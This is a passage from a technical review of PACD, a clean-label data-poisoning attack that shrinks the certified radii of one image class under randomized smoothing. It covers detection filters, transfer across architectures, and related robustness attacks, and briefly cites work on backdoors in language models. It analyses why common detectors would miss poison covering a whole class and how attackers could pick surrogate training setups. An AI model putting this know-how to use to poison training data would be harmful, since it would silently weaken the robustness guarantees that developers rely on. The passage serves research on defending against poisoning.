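Most of the CIFAR-10 ship images lost their certificates. ACA fell from about 85% to about 27%, or from roughly 425 of the 500 test images to 135. The average radius of the images that were still certified also fell, from 0.61 to 0.22. The lost certificates alone would have reduced ACR by 69%, and the smaller radii alone would have reduced it by 64%. The two effects compound to produce the 89% fall in ACR.

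The mean radius fell by 64%, from 0.61 to 0.22, but the radii of the ships that the model still recognises after poisoning probably fell by more. Those ships are likely to be the easier ones, which would have had above-average radii in a clean model.

ACA and ACR count an image as zero when CERTIFY abstains, just as they do when it returns the wrong class. Some of the ship images that lost their certificates may therefore still have been classified correctly, and ordinary accuracy may have fallen less than ACA.

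Sun and colleagues' objection does not overturn the result for ships, because ACR limits how the radii can be distributed. If more than 12% of ships had kept a radius of 0.5 after poisoning, those ships alone would have raised ACR above 0.059. Similarly, at most 24% kept a radius of 0.25. In the clean model, no radius exceeds 0.95, so at least about 20% of ships must have had a radius of 0.5, and at least about 43% a radius of 0.25. The poison therefore reduced certified accuracy at both radii, however the individual radii were distributed.

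For MNIST with SmoothAdv, the evidence is weaker. The two averages could reflect a small loss of agreement across all the digits, or a group of digits losing most of their radius while the rest lost none. The difference matters to a developer because the second pattern would leave certain handwriting styles almost unprotected.

### Effects that nobody measured

Mehra and colleagues' published evaluation code computes a certified radius for each of 500 test images from the target class, but returns only the ACR and ACA. Anyone who reran the code and kept the individual radii could use Φ(R/σ) to convert each radius R to a lower bound on p_A, then plot the distribution that Sun and colleagues recommend. Mehra and colleagues did not report that distribution.

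They also did not report certified radii for the classes they left alone, which makes it harder to tell what the poison did. ACR for a single class is even easier to inflate than ACR for a whole test set. At σ = 0.25, a model that predicted "ship" for every input would have a ship ACR of 0.95, the highest value possible. A poison could also lower the ship ACR just by making the model less likely to predict "ship". The other classes would then gain radius, as the rival class does in the one-dimensional example. If they lost radius too, the poison would be damaging the model more generally.

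Whether a developer who looks only at the overall score would notice the attack also depends on the missing numbers. ACR for ships fell by 0.462, so if the other nine classes stayed the same, the average over all ten would fall by 0.046. That is close to the 0.043 gap between MACER and Gaussian augmentation in Sun and colleagues' comparison at σ = 0.25. A developer might notice a fall of that size, or might attribute it to the training settings. If each of the other classes gained 0.051, the overall ACR would not change. Certifying each class separately would reveal the problem in either case, if the developer had a clean model to compare with.

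Mehra and colleagues reported no results for ImageNet because computing the poison required too much computing power. Certification is a smaller obstacle. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. One class has only 50 of those images, so certifying it would take about 1.5 GPU-hours per model. The resulting estimate would be rough, with a standard error of nearly seven percentage points if the true ACA were 67%.

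In an interview with TechTalks, Mehra suggested computing the poison on part of a large dataset and testing whether it works on the whole dataset. This test would require computing poison for an entire class using a fraction of the other classes' images, then training on the full dataset.

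## Why small clean-label changes are hard to spot

PACD can remove most of a class's certified radius while leaving every label correct and every altered image close to its original. A developer could look for such poison by checking the labels, inspecting the images, applying a statistical filter to the training points, or testing the trained model.

Mehra and colleagues claim that the poison is hard to detect, citing the perturbation budget ε and how the altered images look beside the originals. They did not run an automated detector on it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared detectors on seven more recent or better-known clean-label attacks, but not on PACD. Any estimate of how a filter would do against PACD therefore has to rely on how the filter works and on its results against other poisons.

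### Reading labels and looking at images

People spot wrong labels much more easily than altered images. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned. Across 16 attacks, the annotators caught about 92% of the poisoned images when an attack changed only the labels, and about 89% when it changed both labels and images. When it changed only the images, as PACD does, they missed more than 86%. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90%.

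The annotators also flagged 9% of the clean images. At that rate, a set with 100 poisoned and 900 clean images would produce about 82 false alarms and at most 14 correct detections. But CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and Zeng and colleagues did not test whether people do better with larger photographs.

The annotators had no original images to compare with. Anyone with an untouched copy of CIFAR-10 could find every altered ship image by comparing the files, so PACD is a threat mainly where the attacker's version of the dataset is the only one available.

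Mehra and colleagues attacked MNIST with budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which allow each pixel to change by up to 0, 25, 51 and 76 brightness levels. The victim model used Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25. The target class's ACR fell further with each increase in budget, but the larger changes were visible on inspection, so the researchers used 0.1 in their other MNIST experiments.

An attacker gains relatively little by raising the perturbation budget ε above 0.1. In the main experiment with the same settings, the smallest non-zero budget, ε = 0.1, reduced the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.896 on clean data to 0.325. That is a drop of 0.571, and a larger budget could lower the ACR by at most another 0.325.

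A program may easily detect a change that people overlook. Almost all the background pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of exactly zero. If the poison turned some of them faintly grey, a program that counted non-zero pixels would probably separate the altered digits from the clean ones. This check would not work on the CIFAR-10 poison, because photographs have no such constant background.

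### Filters that look for a poisoned minority

Most statistical filters compare features instead of pixels. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, passes each training image through it and records the activations of a layer near the output. Poison that barely changes the pixels can change these activations a great deal, because the network has learned to respond to it.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. Their filter handles one class at a time:

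1. Subtract the average feature vector of the class from each image's feature vector.
2. Find the direction along which the results vary most (the top singular vector).
3. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images and retrain. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the developer expects.

This works when a small group of poisoned images lies far from the rest of its class, because the gap between the groups then accounts for most of the variation. Suppose a share ρ < 1/2 of the class is poisoned, and the features within each group have a standard deviation of at most s in every direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups with few errors if the group averages are at least s√(6/ρ) apart. When a tenth of the class is poisoned, this condition requires a distance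 of about 7.7s.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on backdoors made from mislabelled images. It often removed all the poison, and retraining brought the backdoor's success rate to within 1% of the rate for a clean network. Correctly labelled poison is harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test with 100 poisoned images in a class of about 800. The filter was given the class to search and could flag 135 images, but it caught none of the poison for most pairs of classes. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17.

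*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that splits each class's activations into two clusters. A clean class tends to split into clusters of similar size, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The developer can also retrain without a suspicious cluster and check how the new model classifies its images. If the model mostly assigns them to another class, the cluster is probably poison. The size comparison assumes that the attacker has altered less than half of the class.

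*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes a nearest-neighbour filter. For each training image, the filter finds the k images with the most similar features and removes the image if its label is not the most common among them. The filter is designed for targeted attacks, which aim to have one particular image misclassified. For example, an attacker who wants a particular airplane classified as a frog alters some frog images so that their features resemble the airplane's. The nearest neighbours of the altered images are then mostly airplanes. The filter caught 799 of 800 poisoned images from one such attack and removed only 0.6% of the clean ones.

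It did much worse in Han and colleagues' tests. They put 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set, and limited each pixel change to eight brightness levels, about the same as PACD's limit. These are the average results for two targeted attacks:

| Filter | Bullseye Polytope: poison found | Total images removed | Gradient matching: poison found | Total images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
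| Deep k-NN | 65 | 252 | 19 | 205 |
| META-SIFT | 70 | 1,000 | 24 | 1,000 |
| EPIC | 448 | 9,243 | 58 | 19,405 |
| SAGE | 500 | 847 | 482 | 844 |

EPIC removes images whose training gradients are unlike those of other images. Against gradient matching, it discarded 39% of the dataset but left most of the poison. Zeng and colleagues designed META-SIFT to pick out a small clean subset, not to find every poisoned image, which partly explains its low scores. A defense can also find little of the poison and still stop most attacks, as when Deep k-NN reduced gradient matching's success rate from 75% to 10%.

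SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, does far better, but the developer must also supply a few images that an expert has already confirmed as clean or poisoned. By default, SAGE uses 22 such images, with two clean images from each class and two poisoned images in total. A network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, measures how similar each remaining image is to these examples, and SAGE removes the image if the poisoned examples account for at least half of the similarity-weighted vote.

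SAGE was weaker against backdoors, reducing the success rates of four clean-label attacks from 90–94% to 13–46%. Activation clustering cut the success rate of one of them from 91% to 4% but barely affected the other three.

### When the whole class is poisoned

PACD's main attack alters every ship image in the training set, so a filter has no clean ones to compare them with. No one appears to have tested these filters against the attack, but the way they work suggests they would have trouble detecting it.

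The spectral filter begins by subtracting the class average. If the poison moves every ship image's features in the same direction by the same amount, this step removes the shift. Only the variation among the ship images remains, so the filter would discard unusual ones whether or not anyone had tampered with the data.

Activation clustering would still divide the ships into two clusters, but both would consist of altered images. The clusters could easily be similar in size, as in a clean class. Retraining without one cluster would not help much either, because the model would still learn from the altered ships in the other and would probably classify the removed images as ships.

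For nearest-neighbour filtering, Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to more than twice the number of poisoned images. With 4,500 altered ships, k would have to exceed 9,000, the size of two classes. Even then, "ship" could remain the most common label around each altered ship. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes a related failure in targeted attacks, where most of the poisoned images passed the filter once they outnumbered the clean images of the class they were meant to resemble. PACD may be even harder to filter out. If the linear account is right, it moves ships away from the other classes, so an altered ship's neighbours would mostly be other ships.

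META-SIFT searches for a subset of images that, when used to train a model, leaves it performing badly on the rest, on the assumption that clean and poisoned images follow different distributions. It then selects the same number of images from every class to give other defences a clean reference set. With PACD, a tenth of that set would have to be ships, all of them poisoned.

A defence can fail if its reference set is even slightly contaminated. Zeng and colleagues found that replacing one of 100 clean reference images with a poisoned one cut a backdoor detector's success rate from 99.95% to 3.11%. Their test used mislabelled images with a visible trigger, so the figures may not apply to PACD.

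SAGE would need clean ship images from another source. Otherwise its only examples of ships would be poisoned, and it might treat looking like a ship as a sign of poisoning and flag every ship image. Han and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they chose the clean examples without balancing the classes. SAGE then removed 1,500–2,200 clean images, compared with 180–220 when every class was represented.

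PACD's smaller attack, aimed at a single test image, fits the filters' assumptions better because it alters only 11% of the bird images, leaving clean birds for comparison. Spectral filtering may still miss the altered birds if they don't stand out enough, and neighbour-based filtering may miss them if their neighbours are also birds. Some defences don't need to find the poison. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024), for example, denoises the entire training set.

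### Poison that a simple model can learn

Poison that covers a whole class may leave a different trace. Yu and colleagues found that many attacks on accuracy add patterns that a linear classifier can match to the labels. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) use this finding to test a whole dataset by training a very simple model on it and checking the training accuracy. Photographs are hard for a linear model to classify, so high accuracy suggests that the labels can be predicted from something simpler than the pictured objects.

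On clean CIFAR-10, a linear model reached 46.5% accuracy and a two-layer network reached 57.3%. On six poisoned versions, the linear model reached 78–100% and the two-layer network 98–100%. Zhu and colleagues treat accuracy above 70% as a sign of poisoning.

In their other test, they subtract 0.5 from every pixel value of the training images, train a deep network on the result, and test it on unshifted images held out from the same dataset. The shift disrupts what the network would normally learn about the pictured objects but leaves the small added patterns largely usable. Accuracy was 49% for clean data and 98–100% for the six poisons. Accuracy was also high, at 91%, for autoregressive poisoning, whose changes a linear classifier cannot easily learn.

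Small changes can produce such a strong signal because they add up over thousands of pixels. Zhu and colleagues gave each class a random pattern that raised or lowered every colour value by 8/255. A linear classifier that used those patterns as its weights labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images correctly. They also proved that such patterns make a dataset linearly separable with high probability if the images have enough pixels. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, the theorem's lower bound on that probability is below zero, so only the experiment supports the claim in that setting.

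PACD's limit of 0.03 per colour value is almost the same as 8/255, and smaller changes can also be detectable. One type of poison raised the linear model's accuracy from 46.5% to 89% with a limit of just 2/255. But a poison designed to survive adversarial training was harder to separate, and the linear model reached only 78% at 8/255. PACD's poison also has to survive robust training, so it might resemble this one more than the easier cases.

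Zhu and colleagues report that their tests also detect the poison of Tao and colleagues, which is the most relevant here because it targets robustness instead of ordinary accuracy. PACD's changes may plausibly also contain a pattern that a simple model can learn, but nobody has established that they do.

The published tests would probably miss PACD because they score the whole dataset at once. Ships are a tenth of CIFAR-10, so classifying every altered ship correctly could add at most ten percentage points to overall accuracy if accuracy on the other classes stayed the same. The linear model would then reach at most 56.5% and the two-layer network 67.3%, both below the 70% threshold. Zhu and colleagues' pixel-shift test also became less effective when less of the data was poisoned. It detected all five poisons they tried when 60% of the images were altered, but only one when 20% were.

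A developer could instead calculate the simple model's accuracy separately for each class. If it classified nearly all ships correctly but only about half of the images in other classes, the ship images would be worth inspecting. Some classes are easier than others even in clean data, so the developer would also need to know what accuracy to expect for each class without poisoning.

An even simpler check is to average the images. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) note in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* that if an attacker adds the same pattern to every image of a class, the class's average image can reveal it. Suppose each colour value varies between ship images with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The averages of 4,500 suspect images and 500 trusted ones would then typically differ by about 0.012 at any one value by chance alone. A shared shift of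 0.03 would be two and a half times as large, and the developer could look for it across all 3,072 values.

PACD computes a separate change for each ship image, and these changes might partly cancel out in the average. But in the linear model, the poison works only by moving the class average, so an attacker could not hide the shift without reducing the damage. A deep network may respond to changes that don't move the average. Attackers can also avoid adding a fixed pattern. Huang and colleagues apply a different image filter to each class, which changes fine detail but keeps the pictures sharp. These changes would be harder to see in an average image.

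### Testing the trained model

Some tests inspect the trained model for signs of a backdoor. A small trigger that changes the model's prediction must also change its loss sharply, so the loss should curve steeply in the trigger's direction. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) therefore check the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input for large values that a clean model would not have.

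PACD plants no trigger, so there is no single direction for this test to find. It moves the decision boundary closer to clean ship images, which might make the loss more sensitive to small changes to them. It is unknown whether this sensitivity could be distinguished from that of a naturally difficult class.

The damage itself is easier to find than the poison. A backdoor can stay inactive throughout an evaluation, but PACD's effect is present on ordinary clean images. Mehra and colleagues measured it by certifying clean test images of the target class, and a developer with trusted images could do the same for every class. ACA would often reveal much less than the ACR:

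| Setting | ACA, clean | ACA, poisoned | ACR, clean | ACR, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ships, Gaussian augmentation, σ = 0.25 | 85.8% | 26.8% | 0.521 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 ships, SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 | 78.8% | 55.8% | 0.504 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 ships, MACER, σ = 0.25 | 83.8% | 72.4% | 0.593 | 0.379 |
| MNIST digit 8, Gaussian augmentation, σ = 0.50 | 99.2% | 90.7% | 1.481 | 0.733 |

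For models trained with Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, certifying 20 trusted ship images would probably be enough to notice the problem. A clean model should correctly certify about 17 of them, and the poisoned model about five. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, this would take five minutes.

After poisoning, the smoothed classifier still classifies at least 90.7% of the digit 8 test images correctly, since the ACA counts only correctly classified images. A model that has lost half of its certified radius could therefore pass an ordinary accuracy check. The drop with MACER is also easy to miss. The ACR fell by 0.214, but its standard deviation across poisoned training runs was 0.11, so a developer with only one model might attribute the low value to chance.

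These checks depend on test images that the attacker can't alter. If the attacker alters a class before the developer sets aside a test set, the test images will contain the same changes as the training images, and the results can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues studied this problem with poisons that target accuracy. Networks trained on five poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 scored almost 100% on held-out images from the same poisoned data, but only 10–15% on clean images, where guessing would have scored 10%.

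Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for certified radii, but the one-dimensional model suggests the result would be similar, because altered points in that model gained radius while clean ones lost it.

That difference could serve as a warning. A developer could use the same model to certify held-out images of ships from the suspect dataset and images of ships from a trusted source, without training a clean model for comparison. Much larger certified radii for the suspect images would show that the two sets differ in a way that affects the classifier. Poison is one possible reason, but different cameras or easier photographs could have the same effect.

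## Whether the poison works on other training methods and architectures

In most of the results so far, the attacker computed the poison for the same training method, architecture and noise level that the victim used. An attacker who publishes a dataset and waits for someone to train on it will often guess at least one of these wrong. Poison transfers if it still does damage after a wrong guess. Mehra and colleagues tested some mismatches but not others:

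| How the victim differs from the attacker's copy | What the experiments covered |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | three to five new networks per setting |
| Settings within one method | MACER with 16 noisy copies per image instead of 2, and a larger weight on the radius |
| Training method | all three methods, each with poison made against the other two |
| Architecture | ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, with poison made against ResNet-20 |
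| Noise level σ | none |
| Training images | none |

### Other training methods

Mehra and colleagues made separate poison for Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv and MACER, then trained models on each poisoned dataset with the other methods. Attacker and victim both used σ = 0.5 on MNIST and σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10. The target class lost certified radius in every combination. Poison made against Gaussian augmentation was especially effective against the other two methods, although Gaussian augmentation is the simplest of the three. The paper shows the results as bars without printed values, which allows only rough comparisons between pairs.

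An attacker who doesn't know the victim's method could therefore plan for Gaussian augmentation, which also takes far less computation to simulate.

When the attacker planned for the training method the victim actually used, the ship class lost 89% of its ACR under Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, 46% under SmoothAdv and 36% under MACER. SmoothAdv and MACER may resist poisoning better, but the attacker also simulated training with those two methods less faithfully. Against SmoothAdv, the attacker's network took one training step per update of the poison instead of ten.

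The mismatch between the attacker's simulated training and the victim's is larger for MACER. The penalty on small radii has a coefficient of λσ/2, which was 0.125 in the attacker's simulation and 1.5 in the victim's training on CIFAR-10. Because the attacker used such a small penalty and only two noisy copies per image, its simulation was close to Gaussian augmentation. The poison still worked when the victim trained with 16 noisy copies per image, but the 36% may understate what an attacker could do with a better simulation.

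*Pick Your Poison* (2026) examines backdoor attacks on language models in which the attacker chooses which training examples to poison. One way to choose them is to score each example by its estimated effect on a model. The paper reports that scores from at least one other model always gave a stronger backdoor than scores from the victim's own model. That attack selects text examples and doesn't alter pixels, so the result shows only that an exact copy of the victim isn't always the best model for planning an attack.

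The three methods in the cross-method test are closely related. All of them train on noisy images, and Gaussian augmentation is a special case of MACER. The test doesn't cover certified classifiers that work without noise, such as Lipschitz networks.

### Deeper networks

Mehra and colleagues also trained ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 on ship images they had poisoned using the 20-layer ResNet-20. They used Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5 for both the attack and the victim's training, and trained each network from three random starting points. The poison reduced the radii that both deeper networks certified for clean ship images, and fewer of these images received a certificate at all. ResNet-110 has about six times as many weights as ResNet-20, so an attacker can compute the poison on a much smaller network than the victim's.

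These networks differ mainly in depth. They use the same 3 × 3 filters and the same number of channels at each stage, but the deeper ones stack more copies of the same block. The experiment did not cover other designs, such as transformers or VGG networks, which lack the shortcut connections of a ResNet. The researchers also did not test a mismatch in both training method and architecture at once, which a real attacker might face.

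Engstrom and colleagues' attack on accuracy lost about a quarter of its effect on a standard network, which suggests roughly how much a change in design can weaken an attack.

### Why a shifted class would transfer

If the poison works by shifting the target class, it should transfer to other training methods and architectures. The position of the ship images relative to the other classes is a property of the dataset, so every network trained on it has to fit the same displaced images. In the linear model, for example, squared loss and a maximum-margin rule both move the threshold by half the shift. Restarting the attacker's network while computing the poison should also help it transfer.

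The transfer results give the shift account some support. If the poison had exploited peculiarities of a 20-layer network, its effect should have faded on a 110-layer one. But poison that exploited a weakness shared by all ResNets would transfer just as well. A sharper test would use a very different learner, such as a linear classifier on raw pixels. Its certified radii would be small even without poison, but a shift in the data should still reduce them.

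### Why ordinary poison fails against training with noise

The conventional poison barely affected networks trained with noise, probably because noise erases fine detail.

Training on noisy copies is like replacing each image with a cloud of points that has standard deviation σ in every direction. If the density of training images varies along some direction with wavelength ℓ, this blurring multiplies the amplitude of the variation by exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²). At σ = 0.25, variation with a wavelength of 2 retains 73% of its amplitude, while variation with a wavelength of 0.5 retains less than 1%. A shift of the whole class is fully preserved, because blurring a cloud doesn't move its centre.

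Noise also hides patterns confined to a small part of the image. When a filter adds up n colour values, each altered by ε, the signal is nε and the noise has a standard deviation of σ√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is ε√n/σ. With the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.03 and σ = 0.25, this ratio is 0.62 for a 3 × 3 filter, which reads 27 colour values, and 6.7 across all 3,072 values in the image. An attacker can use both local and widespread patterns against a victim they expect to train without noise, but has to rely mainly on widespread ones if they expect noise.

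Mehra and colleagues did not examine whether their conventional poison relied on fine or local patterns. That poison also had a different objective from PACD, so testing poison made to target accuracy, but generated by simulating training with noise, would show which difference matters.

If noise is the reason, transfer should work better in the other direction, because a pattern that survives noise is still there without it. An MNIST experiment with the digit 8 fits this prediction. Poisoning halved the ACR of networks trained with noise at σ = 0.5, but cut it from 0.95 to 0.01 for networks trained without noise. Mehra and colleagues describe the experiment as varying how the victim retrains, which suggests both kinds of network were trained on the same poisoned digits.

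### How other poisoning attacks fared

Many earlier poisoning attacks looked much weaker once other researchers changed the setup. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran four attacks on image classifiers under conditions close to those of the original papers, and the attacks succeeded 69–92% of the time. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

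One of the four attacks, feature collision, makes the features of poisoned images resemble those of the target image. Its success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim's training included random flips and crops. The success rate of convex polytope, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, fell from 88% to 19% under the same conditions. On architectures other than the one used to make the poison, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. Dataset size also affected success, even with the poisoned share fixed at 1%, but with no consistent trend.

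Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a standard test with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. The victim takes a frozen network trained on CIFAR-100 and fits a new final layer to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. These are the success rates of three attacks when the attacker had the victim's network and when the victim used a different architecture:

| Attack | Same network | Different architecture |
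|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% |
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% |

Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell by nine-tenths. The backdoor's success rate didn't fall, but it was already very low, so a small gap between the two columns doesn't always mean that an attack transfers well.

These results don't carry over directly to PACD. The attacks that lost the most effectiveness target a single image and depend on how one particular network represents it, while PACD alters a whole class to shrink its average certified radius. In the CIFAR-10 tests of PACD, the victim models were also trained with random flips and crops, except with SmoothAdv, and this augmentation badly weakened the older attacks. Still, feature collision and convex polytope also looked strong in their original papers, which is a reason to test PACD independently on unrelated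 architectures.

Success also depends on the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get 100 airplane images misclassified as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, with eight attempts for each pair of image and class. The average success rate was 79%. Every attempt worked for 59% of the pairs, but for another 17% the success rate was below 40%. Images that clean networks classified correctly throughout training tended to be harder to poison. This variation makes the small sample in PACD's single-image experiment a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the victim's architecture and training because, they note, attacks planned on a substitute model perform far worse.

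Some newer attacks transfer better. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that its backdoor attacks transferred well on CIFAR-10 when the attacker planned with a different network (ResNet-18, VGG16 or MobileNetV2) or a different optimiser from the victim's. Backdoor attacks have an advantage, though, because the attacker also adds a trigger to the input at test time.

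The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA) is closer to PACD. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, describe how it solves a similar two-level problem, with accuracy as its objective, without choosing a particular network for the victim. It relies on a mathematical result about extremely wide networks, whose training follows a fixed measure of similarity between images:

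K(x, x′) = E[∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)]

Here f(x) is the network's output, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights, and E averages over random starting weights. K is large when a training step on one image would strongly affect the output for the other. The attacker can use K to calculate the networks' average prediction after a chosen amount of training, without training any of them.

NTGA's poison transfers well between architectures, but Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that adversarial training and image transformations weaken it. Poison can therefore work on many architectures and still fail when the victim changes the training method. PACD's success on deeper ResNets is little evidence of how it would perform against a training method unlike the three it has been tested against.

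### Untested mismatches

In the linear model, the best poison is the same for every noise level. The experiment with two Gaussians is consistent with this: the ACR after poisoning was between 0.354 and 0.359 at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. For a deep network, guessing σ too low is probably worse for the attacker than guessing it too high. With the CIFAR-10 budget, the signal-to-noise ratio of a pattern across the whole image is at most 6.7 at σ = 0.25 but only 1.7 at σ = 1.0. Poison made for σ = 1.0 would therefore probably still work at σ = 0.25, but poison made for σ = 0.25 might not work at σ = 1.0.

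The victim may also mix the poisoned ships with an equal number of clean ones, which would halve the shift in the class average. A deep network might then recover more than half of its lost radius, because it could learn from the clean ships directly.

Larger images might favour the attacker. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing every value by 0.03 produces an ℓ2 distance of 11.6, seven times the maximum for CIFAR-10. Researchers use similar values of σ for both image sizes, so the certified radii don't grow in proportion. It is unknown whether PACD could benefit from this, because its largest test images are 32 × 32.

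Mehra and colleagues trained every victim from scratch, but many developers now start from a pretrained network. If a developer freezes that network and trains only a new final layer, the poison can move the decision boundary only to the extent that it changes the features the frozen network computes from the poisoned images. PACD chooses its changes for networks that learn their features from the poisoned images, so those changes may have little effect on features learned from other data.

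A developer who uses denoised smoothing might instead train a whole classifier on the poisoned images without noise and put a downloaded denoiser in front of it. The MNIST result suggests that leaving out the noise would not protect the classifier. But the denoiser would change the classifier's inputs at test time, which could reduce or increase the damage.

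## Other training-time attacks on robustness and certification

PACD alters one class's training images and needs nothing more from the attacker once the victim starts training, whereas Tao and colleagues alter every training image to weaken the robustness of a model that uses adversarial training without smoothing. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes an attack that makes certification fail on any input that carries a trigger. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents DIFF2, a backdoor placed in the kind of denoiser that developers download for denoised smoothing.

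| Attack | What the attacker controls | Labels | Trigger at test time | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACD, Mehra and colleagues | pixels of one class's training images | correct | no | certified radii of that class |
| Stability attack, Tao and colleagues | pixels of all training images | correct | no | accuracy under attack, all classes |
| Certifier backdoor, Lorenz and colleagues | the training process, or 1% extra images | random on the extra images | yes | share of triggered inputs certified |
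| DIFF2, Li and colleagues | the denoiser | none needed | yes | certified accuracy on triggered inputs |

### Stability attacks on adversarial training

Tao and colleagues' stability attack tries to make a model less robust by altering its training data. The victim searches for the worst small change to each training image and trains on the result. This gives no certificate, so researchers measure the model's robustness by attacking it. The attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, which is almost the same as PACD's limit on CIFAR-10, but can alter images in every class. Tao and colleagues give the example of an organisation that releases data for peer assessment but doesn't want competitors to build a robust model from it.

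They explain the attack with a simple model. Each point has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ ~ N(y, s²), and x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of each feature, and η is much smaller than 1. Each weak feature predicts the label poorly alone, but many together are informative, so the most accurate linear classifier uses them all, with weight 1 on the strong feature and η on each weak one. This classifier is fragile because a test-time attacker who can change every feature by 2η can reverse the sign of each weak feature's mean, whereas a robust classifier uses only the strong feature, x₁.

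Suppose η = 0.1, d = 300 and s = 1/3, and the test-time attacker can change each feature by 0.2. The classifier that uses every feature is right on almost all clean points but fewer than 1% of attacked ones. The classifier that uses only x₁ is right on 99.9% of clean points and 99.2% of attacked ones.

Adversarial training on clean data finds the robust classifier. If it allows changes of up to 0.2 per feature, a feature helps only when its mean in the training data is more than 0.2 from zero; otherwise the worst-case change cancels whatever the feature contributes. The poison can move the weak features past that threshold. For points with label +1, the means are:

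| Training data | Strong feature | Each weak feature | Features the trained classifier uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.1 | strong only |
| Shifted by 0.2 towards the wrong label | 0.8 | −0.1 | strong only |
| Shifted by 0.2 towards the true label | 1.2 | 0.3 | all |

Tao and colleagues prove both results for linear classifiers. A shift of size ε towards the wrong label is harmless if ε is at least η/2 and less than 1/2. A shift of the same size towards the true label always makes adversarial training with budget ε produce the fragile classifier. The poison adds ε to every feature and the training subtracts it, so the victim fits the original data as if it had trained without a defence. A larger training budget can counter this.

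In the linear analysis of PACD, too, the harmful direction is away from the other class. But PACD moves only one class, while Tao and colleagues move both, and this greatly affects the certified radius. With the same numbers and a linear classifier that the victim fits with squared loss and Gaussian augmentation, a test point at the target class's clean mean starts with a certified radius of 2.0. If the attacker moves both classes apart by 0.2 in every feature, the boundary stays in the middle and the radius falls only to 1.91. If the attacker moves only the target class, the radius falls to 0.27.

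The theorem on hypocritical shifts is therefore weak support for PACD, despite the shared direction. It describes how poison can undo the feature selection that adversarial training performs, but in this model, training with only Gaussian augmentation never performs that selection.

### Hypocritical perturbations on images

For real images, Tao and colleagues first train their own network, the crafting model. They then adjust each training image to lower that network's loss on the correct label, whereas an adversarial example raises the loss. They call these changes hypocritical because the changes make the image look easier to classify but cause the victim model to rely on fragile features.

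The attack worked best when the crafting model was slightly robust, after ten epochs of adversarial training with a budget of 2/255. In the simple model, too, the weak features withstand very small changes, so a classifier that uses them has some robustness.

Unlike PACD, the procedure doesn't simulate the victim's training or compute a hypergradient. It poisoned CIFAR-10 in 36 minutes, while a related method called robust error-minimizing noise took more than 22 hours. The two did about the same damage, with accuracy under attack at 32.8% and 33.1%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

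In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the poison reduced the victim's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, from 47.0% to 35.4%. Ordinary accuracy, measured on unaltered test images, rose from 82% to 88%, so a developer who checked only that would think the poisoned data was better. PACD, by contrast, usually lowers both ordinary accuracy and certified radii. Four older poisons, all designed to reduce ordinary accuracy, left accuracy under AutoAttack between 44.8% and 47.3%.

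The pattern held on three other datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.5% to 35.4% while ordinary accuracy rose by two points. But shifting images towards the wrong label also lowered accuracy under AutoAttack on SVHN, to 42.5%, although this shift is harmless according to the theorem. The simple model is therefore correct about which direction is more harmful but underestimates the damage from the other.

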